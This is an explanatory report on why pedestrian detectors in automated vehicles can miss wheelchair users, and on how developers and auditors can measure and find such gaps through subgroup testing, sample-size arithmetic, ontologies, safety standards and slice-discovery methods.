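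Context should matter a great deal when a shape is blurred and hardly at all when it is clear, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people and posts are equally common at a crossing, but posts are ten times as common as people at a roadside. If a person is twice as likely as a post to produce a certain blurred shape, the probability that the shape is a person is 0.67 at the crossing and 0.17 at the roadside. If the shape is clear enough that a person is 1,000 times as likely to produce it, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.99. Testers should therefore report the effect of context separately for clearly visible people and for small or hidden ones.

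Some evidence suggests that context helps pedestrian detection. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) built a detector for people in orchards that uses more of the surrounding image. It outperformed three leading detectors from urban benchmarks, especially on people who appeared small. The detectors also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of context alone.

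Reducing a detector's dependence on context need not make it worse on ordinary images. Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 edited images to the usual 118,000 and retrained YOLO26M. Depending on the type of edit, the new versions missed 9% to 22% fewer objects in 990 unedited test images, but they also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, some of which may be false alarms. The reported average precision (AP) doesn't show whether they are. For every version it equals exactly one minus the misses per image, which suggests that it is actually recall, a measure that doesn't count false alarms.

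### Clothing and other features of pedestrians

Researchers can also vary a pedestrian's features physically, which avoids editing artefacts. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes its track tests of automatic emergency braking. Three 2023 cars approached an adult dummy at 25 mph as it crossed their path, and the researchers varied its clothing and the lighting. The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average with low beams.

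| Car | Added lighting | Black clothing | Black with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

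The strips ran along the dummy's limbs and joints, as they do on many road workers' uniforms. Under 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by an average of 84% when the dummy wore black clothing, but didn't slow at all when the strips were added. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every run but one, so the strips don't make detection impossible.

Because clothing was the only difference within each row, the test shows that the strips affected braking, but not how. Braking depends on the sensors and on several programs besides the detector, and bright reflections might have disrupted the camera image before the detector processed it. IIHS says the reason for the failures is unclear.

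Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a case closer to the problem of missing wheelchair users. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. He gives this as an example of a system treating anything yellow as a road sign. If he is right about the cause, the omission led the system to learn a shortcut. In a magazine article that quotes Koopman, Ansys (2020), a maker of engineering software, describes a similar failure involving a construction worker's neon yellow vest, so both accounts may concern the same system. Koopman gives no figures and describes no controlled test. Such a test could compare the system's detections in photographs of the same worker in the same place, first in a yellow vest and then in a blue one.

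Other work varies the road surface or the person's pose. *Understanding the Risks of Asphalt Art* (Ma, Enan and colleagues, 2025) studies how artwork painted on crosswalks affects how well a pretrained detector detects pedestrians. For their orchard dataset, Pezzementi and colleagues filmed each person in the same outfit in several poses, including standing, crouching, walking and lying on the ground, and recorded the pose with each video. Researchers can therefore compare recall between poses without differences in clothing or build, although distance and foliage may still vary.

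None of these tests isolates a seated posture or the wheelchair, so they can't show whether either one causes detectors to miss wheelchair users.

### A test for wheelchair users

Such a test needs only a camera, a closed street and people who can take each position, such as wheelchair users who can stand for a short time. The tester photographs each person standing, sitting on a bench and sitting in a wheelchair, at the same marked spot, in the same clothes and facing the same way. A seated person looks shorter, so the tester also zooms out and takes a second standing photograph in which the person is as tall, in pixels, as when seated.

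| Standing | On a bench | In a wheelchair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Found | The detector needs neither a standing posture nor the absence of a wheelchair |
| Found | Missed | Missed | It relies on a standing posture or the outline of straight legs |
| Found | Found | Missed | The wheelchair lowers the score, perhaps by hiding the body or by resembling a bicycle |
| Found | Missed | Found | It uses the wheelchair as a sign of a person, or the bench interferes |

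A few extra photographs would help separate these explanations. A photograph of someone standing behind a low wall hides the legs but keeps the standing posture. One of someone standing next to an empty wheelchair shows whether the chair lowers the score without a change of posture. A photograph of an empty wheelchair alone tests for false alarms. Benches may be associated with people in the training data, so the tester should repeat the seated photographs with a plain box as the seat.

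The tester should record both whether the benchmark would count a hit and the highest confidence of any box that covers the person's head and torso, because the benchmark may count a box that leaves out the wheelchair as a miss even though the detector found the person. Suppose the average confidence is 0.90 for standing people of matched size, 0.80 for people on the bench and 0.35 for people in the wheelchair. Sitting down then lowers confidence by 0.10, and replacing the bench with a wheelchair lowers it by another 0.45. The test would need many people, several wheelchairs and more than one street before these averages meant much.

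Even a clear result would show only what the detector relies on, not whether missing training data caused that reliance. To test the cause, researchers could run the same photographs through pairs of detectors trained on matched images with and without wheelchair users, as in the experiment proposed earlier. If the detectors trained without wheelchair users showed a much larger drop in confidence from the standing photographs to the wheelchair photographs, the missing data probably caused the difference.

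## Why ordinary testing does not reveal the gap

Developers ordinarily run a detector on a test set, compute one score for everyone in it, and compare that score with the previous version's. A detector can miss most wheelchair users and still score well if the test set contains few of them. A tester could check for this by photographing the same person standing, on a bench and in a wheelchair, but would have reason to do so only if they already suspected a problem.

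### One score for everyone

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 labelled people, 20 of them wheelchair users, and the detector finds 95% of the people on foot but only 20% of the wheelchair users. Its overall recall is

$$\frac{0.95\times 9{,}980+0.20\times 20}{10{,}000}=\frac{9{,}481+4}{10{,}000}=94.85\%$$

With 95% recall on both groups, overall recall would have been 95.00%. The failure lowers it by 0.15 percentage points, which is the gap between the groups (75 points) multiplied by the wheelchair users' share of the test set (0.2%). Missing all 20 would lower it by only 0.19 points. Both drops are smaller than the standard error of a recall near 95% measured on 10,000 independent people, which is about 0.22 points. Even 20 wheelchair users is a generous assumption, since there would be about seven at the rate of one in 1,500 that Fernández Llorca and colleagues found.

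The same arithmetic can lead a developer to choose the worse detector for wheelchair users. Suppose a second version finds 94.8% of people on foot and 95% of wheelchair users. Its overall recall is 94.80%, slightly below the first version's 94.85%, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring version discards it. The choice is defensible by headcount, because the second version finds 15 more wheelchair users but 20 fewer people on foot. But the version the developer keeps misses four fifths of wheelchair users, and the overall score does not show this. Developers make such comparisons many times while they build a detector.

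### Test data with the same omissions

A test set taken from the same footage as the training set has the same omissions. If the footage contains no wheelchair users, recall for them is undefined because the test set has none to detect.

If wheelchair users appear in the test images without bounding boxes, the score is misleading. When a detector finds 20 of them, all 20 detections count as false alarms, while a detector that misses them gets none. If two detectors do equally well on people on foot, the one that misses wheelchair users therefore has the higher precision. Marking wheelchair users as ignore regions would remove the penalty, but detecting them correctly would still not raise the score.

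One possible check is to test the detector on a dataset that someone else recorded. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) trained detectors on one of two datasets and tested them on both. The datasets were Caltech, from Los Angeles, and CityPersons, from 27 cities in and around Germany. The table gives the log-average miss rate in per cent, where lower is better. ALFNet, CSP and BGCNet are designed specifically for pedestrians, while Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are general object detectors.

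| Detector | Tested on Caltech, trained on Caltech | Tested on Caltech, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

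All five detectors did worse on a dataset they had not trained on. CSP's miss rate more than doubled on Caltech when it was trained on CityPersons instead, and quadrupled on CityPersons when it was trained on Caltech. The detectors' ranking also changed. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN use the same network to extract features, and BGCNet did better whenever they were trained and tested on the same dataset, but worse in both cross-dataset tests.

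Hasan and colleagues give two reasons: designers have fitted pedestrian detectors too closely to the popular benchmarks, and the training images show too few people in too few kinds of scene. As evidence for the first, they compared a version of Faster R-CNN adapted for pedestrians with a plain version built on the same feature network. When both were trained and tested on Caltech, the adapted version did better (8.7 against 12.2, where lower is better). When both were trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, it did worse (21.1 against 17.6). But when they were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, it did better again (46.9 against 52.4), so the adaptations hurt in only one of the two transfers.

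Hasan and colleagues mention an adaptation that could matter a good deal for wheelchair users, a constraint on the ratio of a box's width to its height. Suppose a detector always draws boxes with a ratio of 0.4, which suits someone on foot. A wheelchair user seen from the side might need a ratio of 0.9. If the detector gets the height right, the IoU is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and the detection counts as a miss. The labels in Caltech and CityPersons also have a fixed ratio, so a test on either dataset would not reveal the problem.

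The rules about whom to count can also hide wheelchair users. The miss rates in the table cover only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Suppose a standing person is 1.7 metres tall and a wheelchair user is 1.3 metres tall. The wheelchair user drops below 50 pixels at about three quarters of the distance from the camera at which the standing person does. Between those two distances, the benchmark counts only the standing person.

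*Pedestrian Detection* (2022) repeats the cross-dataset comparison and reaches the same conclusion, that general object detectors usually transfer better than specialised ones. It uses the same two datasets and many of the same detectors, so it adds little independent support.

Testing a detector across datasets does not measure the gap for wheelchair users. Moving from Caltech to CityPersons changes the city, the camera, the crowding and the labels, but both datasets contain hardly any wheelchair users. Hasan and colleagues count only 1,273 different people in Caltech's 13,674 labels. If one person in 1,500 uses a wheelchair, we would expect fewer than one wheelchair user among them. A detector can therefore do well on Caltech, or transfer well between the two datasets, without having to detect a wheelchair user.

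For the same reason, near-human performance on a benchmark gives no reason to expect near-human performance on wheelchair users. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on a large mixed collection of street and surveillance images and then on EuroCity Persons. This reduced the detector's miss rate on Caltech to 2.5%, against a human baseline of 0.88%. They describe the result as close to human performance, which may be fair for the people in Caltech.

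### Too few independent cases

Even a developer who scores wheelchair users separately may have too few of them. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer needs enough cases that a detector with a 1% miss rate would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

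$$0.99^n\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, a developer needs to test it on 299 wheelchair users without a single miss. If the detector misses one, the developer needs 473. If a test set contains only 20 wheelchair users and the detector finds them all, the developer can rule out only miss rates above about 14% at the same confidence level.

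At one wheelchair user per 1,500 people, a test set drawn from ordinary street footage would need roughly 450,000 labelled people to include 299 wheelchair users. The six datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined contain only slightly more than 450,000 people in total, so the test would leave few for training.

Finding a large gap takes far fewer cases than ruling out a small one. If a detector found 95% of wheelchair users, it would miss four or more out of 20 less than 2% of the time. Missing 16, as in the example above, would be practically impossible. So 20 wheelchair users are too few to show that a detector is reliable for them, but plenty to show that it is very bad, if someone looks at their results separately.

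Counting video frames as separate cases makes a test look much stronger than it is. If a detector finds a wheelchair user in one frame, it will probably find the same person half a second later, in the same chair and the same light. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person, from 0 for unrelated frames to 1 for frames that always give the same result. The 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes may show as few as 13 people, or about 39 boxes each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 25 independent cases. Suppose a detector found the person in all 503 boxes. A developer who treated the boxes as independent would conclude that the miss rate was below 0.6%, whereas 25 cases support only a limit of about 11%.

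The calculation also assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of those the detector will encounter. Filming 299 different people outside one hospital would satisfy the requirement for independence, but many of them might be in the hospital's own chairs with someone pushing, and the result would apply only to people like those filmed. Even if the miss rate for wheelchair users as a whole is correctly limited to 1%, the detector could still miss everyone in a group that makes up less than 1% of wheelchair users.

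### Why a detector can be confidently wrong

A detector's confidence score depends on which side of the learned boundary an image's features fall, and how far from it. The score does not measure how closely the image resembles the training images, so a developer who reviews low-confidence boxes may not find the people who look unlike those in the training images.

The two-signal detector from earlier in the report shows how this can go wrong. A common formula converts its score $s$ into a pedestrian probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the detector trains only on walkers and background, with both weights starting at zero. Each example then increases the leg weight twice as much as the head-and-torso weight. Longer training makes both weights larger but keeps their ratio the same, so a wheelchair user's score is always −0.6 times a walker's.

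| Walker's score | Confidence that a walker is a pedestrian | Wheelchair user's score | Confidence that a wheelchair user is background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.6 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.8 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.999 | −4.2 | 0.985 |

The detector's confidence that the wheelchair user is background increases even though its training data included no wheelchair users. Higher weights lower the loss on walkers, and no training example penalizes those weights. With other features, the same process could make a detector confident and correct about wheelchair users, so high confidence is not evidence that the detector is right or wrong.

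Developers can check whether confidence scores are accurate on average, for instance whether about 90% of boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. This check has the same weakness as overall recall. If the detector gives 16 wheelchair users a pedestrian probability of 0.015, the check averages them with many thousands of background candidates whose similarly low probabilities are right, so the errors barely change the result.

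Reviewing uncertain boxes fails because a wheelchair user's confidence score can be too low for the box to be selected. Suppose a developer has someone check every box with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.6. The reviewer will see half-hidden walkers and odd-looking signposts, but not a wheelchair user whose box scored 0.015. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would include that person, along with an enormous number of boxes on walls and trees, and the results of Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that some missed people would still have no usable box.

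In a labelled test set, the annotator's box shows that a person was there even if the detector missed them. Footage from cars on the road usually has no such labels. A false alarm leaves a detection box in the log and may make the car brake unnecessarily, which a passenger can report. If the detector never finds a person, the log looks the same as one from an empty street, unless another sensor registers the person or the car hits them. The errors developers learn about from road use therefore probably underrepresent misses relative to false alarms.

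### A wheelchair user who travels backwards

The best-known story about a confident error of this kind comes from Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada. The earliest version, in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), describes her friend Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder, and sometimes follows a path that seems erratic. Well-meaning strangers at intersections may grab his chair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus predicted that machines would understand him no better, but she did not report testing this.

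*Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes at length a blog post that Treviranus published in October 2018. In it, she recalls showing footage of a friend, this time a woman, to several models for guiding automated vehicles, all of which "chose to run her over". She was told that the models were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When she came back to try "the smarter models", they ran her friend over "with greater confidence".

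A workshop on disability and AI took place in the same month. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) includes an account of it, which mentions a participant whose friend moves backwards in this way. Treviranus is a co-author of the paper, but the account does not mention a test.

Many readers know the story from Moura (2022), *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund. According to Moura, the system failed to recognise the woman as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Moura calls this anecdotal evidence. Nonprofit Quarterly quoted the passage to support a broader claim, that a self-driving car's sensors register people only if they move in an expected way, such as walking. That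 claim is too strong, because the detectors in X-World did worse on wheelchair users but still found some of them.

People often add that more training data made the models more confident in their error. The passage that Whittaker and colleagues quote attributes the confidence to "smarter models" but doesn't explain why they were smarter. Moura adds that someone told Treviranus the model would improve with more images of wheelchair users. Together, the two accounts suggest that the developers added such images before the second test, which is plausible, but neither account states it. The story is an anecdote, not a published experiment, and the accounts don't name the models, describe their output or give a confidence figure, so nobody could repeat the test from them.

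Treviranus's own explanation differs from Moura's. She presumes that the models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and therefore predicted that her friend would go in the opposite direction. If so, they had detected the wheelchair but predicted its path wrongly, and more data could make the error worse. Suppose a program uses a standard rule to estimate the probability that a wheelchair moves the way its user faces, giving $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ examples that all moved that way. The probability is 0.92 after ten examples and 0.999 after 1,000, so more data makes the program assign a higher probability that a woman rolling backwards into the road is leaving it.

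Whether more data can solve the problem depends on which data a developer adds, so Whittaker and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no amount can. Footage of people who travel backwards would lower the estimate, and X-World's Cityscapes detector became much better at detecting wheelchair users after training on real images that included them. But if Treviranus is right about the cause, a separate recall score for wheelchair users would not have revealed the error either, because the detector would have found her friend in every frame.

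## How missing groups are found

A developer can compute recall for wheelchair users only after someone has thought to treat them as a group. Methods for finding missing groups differ in how much the developer must already know. Some start with a list of the people a detector has to find, some need only an attribute that annotators can see in the images, and some search for unnamed subgroups on which the detector performs poorly.

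### Writing down who counts as a pedestrian

Defining "pedestrian" before collecting data takes care, because the obvious definition leaves out wheelchair users. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and suggests writing "person" instead to express what the developer wants.

Defining a pedestrian by a list of body parts does not solve the problem either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a definition based on legs, torso, arms and head, but notes that these parts are as hard to specify for a program as a pedestrian is. Such a rule is a sufficient condition, so it does not exclude a person whose legs are hidden or missing. A developer who treated it as a necessary condition would build the shortcut of identifying pedestrians by their legs into the specification.

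Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed in *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components* (2019) that developers build a widely accepted description of "pedestrian" and compare datasets and trained models with it. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, built one mostly from text:

1. They searched Google Books for words next to "pedestrian" and for verbs and nouns up to four words away, then added related words from two online word finders. This produced 3,273 words, of which 1,207 were different.
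2. They scored how similarly each word and "pedestrian" are used in Wikipedia and in Google News, and kept the top quarter from each source (227 and 226 words).
3. They arranged the remaining words into topics and relations.
4. They compared the result with common datasets and found that "wheelchair" was in their description but missing from most of the datasets.

The relations are three-part statements such as "pedestrian has wheelchair". *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) explains that a program can query statements in this subject-predicate-object form. The researchers collected images of wheelchair users and retrained a detector on them.

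Text is a useful source because people write about wheelchairs even if no recording car has ever filmed one. *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, a later study by the same group (Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues, 2022), also extracted terms from the images of five existing datasets. This added terms for clothing and surroundings, but it can't add a group that those datasets lack.

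Text mining finds groups more easily when they have a common name. "Wheelchair" scored 0.51 for similarity to "pedestrian" in the later study, well above the cut-offs of 0.33 for Wikipedia and 0.21 for Google News. People who push their wheelchairs backwards with their feet, as Treviranus's friend does, have no specific word that could be scored. In the first study, about 300 of the 1,207 words were also excluded because they were not in the Wikipedia word list. Barzamini and colleagues describe these as among the least relevant.

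### Checking combinations of attributes

A dataset may include every kind of pedestrian but show wheelchair users only on dry days. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) addresses this problem with an ontology, a formal description of what can occur in a scene and in what combinations. The permitted combinations divide the data into non-overlapping groups, and the training data is complete if it contains every permitted combination. How detailed the ontology should be remains an open question.

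The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a developer lists five kinds of mobility (on foot, cane, walker, manual wheelchair, powered wheelchair), three of light, three of weather, four directions of travel, two degrees of visibility and three places. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3, or 1,080 combinations, and few datasets could fill them all. Combinatorial coverage offers a less demanding target, the share of smaller combinations that appear at least once:

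$$C_t=\frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ attribute values found in the data}}{\text{combinations of } t \text{ attribute values that are possible}}$$

In this example there are 20 single values, 164 pairs and 706 triples. A dataset can reach $C_1 = 100\%$ with one daytime image of each kind of wheelchair user. To reach $C_2 = 100\%$, it must also show both kinds of wheelchair at night and in the rain. It need not show either kind on a rainy night, because that combination is a triple. Coverage measures only whether a combination appears, so one image of a powered wheelchair at night is enough to cover that pair, but it is too little to train a detector or estimate its recall.

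### What safety standards require

Safety methods and standards require developers to look for gaps of this kind. Under AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety argument for a machine-learned component, developers derive data requirements from safety requirements and check the data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For wheelchair users, relevance could mean images from the kinds of street where the car will drive, and completeness could mean wheelchair users at every distance and in all lighting. Accuracy would require a box around each wheelchair user, and balance would require enough of them for training and testing.

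*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues) likewise argues that explicit and concrete safety requirements should drive this work. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) cautions that traditional ways of writing such requirements may not suit components that learn from data.

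Requirements can also cover image quality rather than the people in the images. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) uses studies of human perception to define a range of image changes that a detector must tolerate. A detector could meet that requirement on images of people walking and still miss wheelchair users.

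ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers malfunctions, but a detector that misses wheelchair users because of its training data may be working as built. ISO 21448 covers hazards from this kind of inadequacy. Developers who follow it try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Barzamini and colleagues write that the standard's precursor gave no clear guidance on gaps in what a detector learns from its data.

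UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/PAS 8800 among documents that stress complete data. Completeness is usually judged against the operational design domain, the description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. If that description covers roads and weather in detail but mentions people only as "pedestrians", a dataset without a single wheelchair user could pass as complete.

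### Labelling an attribute and comparing groups

If a group is visible in the test images but the labels don't identify it, a developer can add the labels and compare recall. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for age, gender and skin tone in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, testing eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators independently labelled the age and gender of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. Skin-tone labels already existed for 3,513 people in BDD100K.

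Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading when a group is rare. Children were about 3% of the people labelled for age, so two annotators who each chose "child" at random 3% of the time would agree on 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for the age labels ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, so the annotators agreed on nearly everyone, and chance explains little of their agreement. The same check would be essential for wheelchair users, who are even rarer.

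The table gives the percentage of each group that the detectors missed, according to the 2023 preprint.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light-skinned people | Dark-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 26.9 | 53.0 | 8.1 | 38.8 |
| RetinaNet | 20.9 | 48.9 | 10.8 | 38.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.9 | 28.3 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7.9 | 30.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
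| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 26.9 | 46.6 | 31.1 | 38.6 |

On average, the detectors' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned than for light-skinned people. King's College London publicised both figures in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023).

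The preprint's skin-tone gap nearly disappeared in the revised version. Almost all of it came from YOLOX and RetinaNet, and the gap for the other six detectors averages only 0.24 points. After the revision, neither YOLOX nor RetinaNet misses more than 5.3% of dark-skinned people at any level of image contrast, down from 38.8% for both in the preprint, and the average skin-tone gap across detectors falls to 0.44 points. Miss rates for children changed for all four general object detectors but stayed the same for the four designed for pedestrians, which suggests that the team reran or rescored the general ones. The abstract of the published article, *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025), no longer mentions a skin-tone gap.

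The age gap persisted in the published version, at 20.14 points, but a shortage of children in the training data may not have caused it. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because children tend to have smaller bounding boxes and detectors miss small boxes more often. The gap remained when they repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, so the imbalance in the test data did not create it. That test doesn't measure the effect of an imbalance in the training data. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help show whether size explains the gap.

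The press release made two claims that the audit did not test. It named uneven training data as a major cause of the gaps. It also quoted a researcher who was "quite sure" that commercial systems have the same problem because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source software. That may be true, but the audit did not include any manufacturer's system.

Wilson and colleagues (2019) had reported that detectors did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K. They used average precision, while Li and colleagues used miss rates, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both results come from the same dataset, so they would not have been independent evidence even if they had agreed.

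A developer who compares groups only across the whole test set may also miss a gap that appears in one kind of scene. In the preprint, the detectors missed about 20% of both men and women by day, but 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women at night. The published version still reports a significant gender gap at night.

The audit did not cover disability. Li and colleagues considered it too ambiguous to identify consistently from a vehicle's camera, which is true of many disabilities but much less so of wheelchair use. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had recorded means of transport for nearly everyone in their samples. A larger obstacle is the small number of cases: at one wheelchair user per 1,500 people, the 20,115 people labelled for age would include about 13.

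### Letting a model add the labels

Labelling thousands of people by hand is expensive, so Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on image-text pairs to score how well a phrase fits an image. They cut out each labelled pedestrian, discarded the smallest and used CLIP to assign attributes such as age and clothing colour. They then ran a program to search for attributes, or pairs of attributes, for which the detector had a high error rate.

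A version of Faster R-CNN trained and tested on BDD100K had an error rate of 22% on the worst of the top five subgroups, compared with about 6% for all pedestrians. That subgroup contained 14% of the pedestrians. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of weak subgroups for this detector and for a model tested on Cityscapes. The skin-colour finding may be unreliable because only an estimated 55% of CLIP's "dark skin" labels were correct in Cityscapes, compared with 82% in BDD100K.

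Wrong labels do the most damage when the group is rare. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, 20 of them wheelchair users, and the detector misses 80% of the wheelchair users and 5% of everyone else. CLIP labels 18 of the 20 correctly but also labels 100 other people as wheelchair users. The detector's miss rate among these 118 people is about 16%, so a disastrous failure looks like a moderate one. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for such errors with a formula that can be written as

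$$e=\frac{b\,e_1-(1-a)\,e_0}{a+b-1}$$

where $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the miss rates among people labelled and not labelled as wheelchair users, $a$ is the share of the first group who really are wheelchair users, and $b$ is the share of the second group who really are not. The formula assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on whether CLIP's label was right. In the example, $a$ is about 0.153 and $b$ is 0.9998, and the formula recovers the true miss rate of 80%.

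It is hard to estimate $a$ accurately. The researchers estimate label quality from 60 hand-checked images per attribute, and a sample of that size could easily put $a$ at 0.10 or 0.20. The formula would give an impossible miss rate of about 120% at 0.10 and a rate of 62% at 0.20. The researchers discard results when the denominator is close to zero, but for a group this rare, a developer would do better to look through all 118 images and remove the mislabeled ones.

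The correction worked reasonably well on 202,599 photographs of celebrities with known attributes. A general image classifier recognised 94.4% of the photographs as showing a person, but the subgroups with the highest error rates all wore hats. The classifier often labelled these photographs "artifact", probably because it responded to the hat instead of the wearer. Among women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. A pedestrian detector could make a similar error by responding to a wheelchair instead of the person using it.

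### Searching for subgroups that nobody has named

CLIP can apply only the labels a developer thinks of, so a search over those labels won't find wheelchair users if the list stops at age, clothing and skin colour. Methods for automatic subgroup discovery, which researchers usually call slice discovery, don't start from a list. Domino, one of the best known, follows roughly these steps:

1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP turns each image, here a cut-out of one labelled person, into a long list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers.
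2. **Cluster by error.** The program groups people who look alike and whom the detector treated alike, so that some groups contain mostly missed people.
3. **Describe.** A language model proposes phrases, and the program picks the ones that best fit each weak group.

The second step has to balance appearance against error. A simple version assigns each person $i$ to the group $k$ with the smallest value of

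$$\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2+\gamma\,(e_i-\bar e_k)^2$$

where $z_i$ is the person's list of numbers, $\mu_k$ is the group's average list, $e_i$ is 1 for a missed person and 0 for a detected one, and $\bar e_k$ is the group's miss rate. Suppose one group consists of detected walkers and another of missed wheelchair users, and the program has to place a missed walker who looks exactly like the average detected walker and lies at a distance of 2 from the wheelchair users. The walker's value is $\gamma$ for the first group and 4 for the second. If $\gamma$ is below 4, the missed walker joins the other walkers. If it is above 4, the walker joins the wheelchair users, and the group becomes a mixture of unrelated errors.

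Something like this seems to have happened when Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on the celebrity photographs. Its top group contained 11,726 photographs and 64% of all the classifier's errors, and its description of the group was too general to be useful. Spotlight, which clusters the tested model's own internal features, found a group of 4,050 photographs with an error rate of 92%, but it does not describe the groups it finds. A third method correctly named hats but missed the attributes that made the problem worse when combined with hats.

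The researchers also measured the overlap between each method's top group and the five weakest subgroups according to the true attributes. They divided the number of photographs in both groups by the number in either, and no result exceeded 0.32. This comparison favours their own method because they defined the correct answers using a list of attributes. A discovery method that found a real weakness outside that list would get no credit for it.

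People can also help with the search. *VISLIX* (2025) displays weak groups and lets users redraw them or create new ones with a text query. It found 13 weak groups for a car detector, including one whose errors occurred mainly at an airport. One expert suspected that snow was a problem, searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider to set the group's limits. The resulting group had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, with five false alarms and eight misses, which implies only three correct detections. These results justify collecting more images of snow but do not establish a weakness, especially as the expert chose the limits by hand.

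All these methods need labelled images, because without labels nobody knows whom the detector missed. Rare-example mining can search unlabelled footage. It looks for candidates that differ from the training data, for example by measuring the distance from each candidate's features to its tenth-nearest neighbour among the training examples. Suppose this distance is about 1 for most walkers, 1.2 for a half-hidden walker and 4 for a wheelchair user. A review of the rarest candidates would include the wheelchair user, even if the detector's confidence was so low that a review of uncertain boxes would leave them out.

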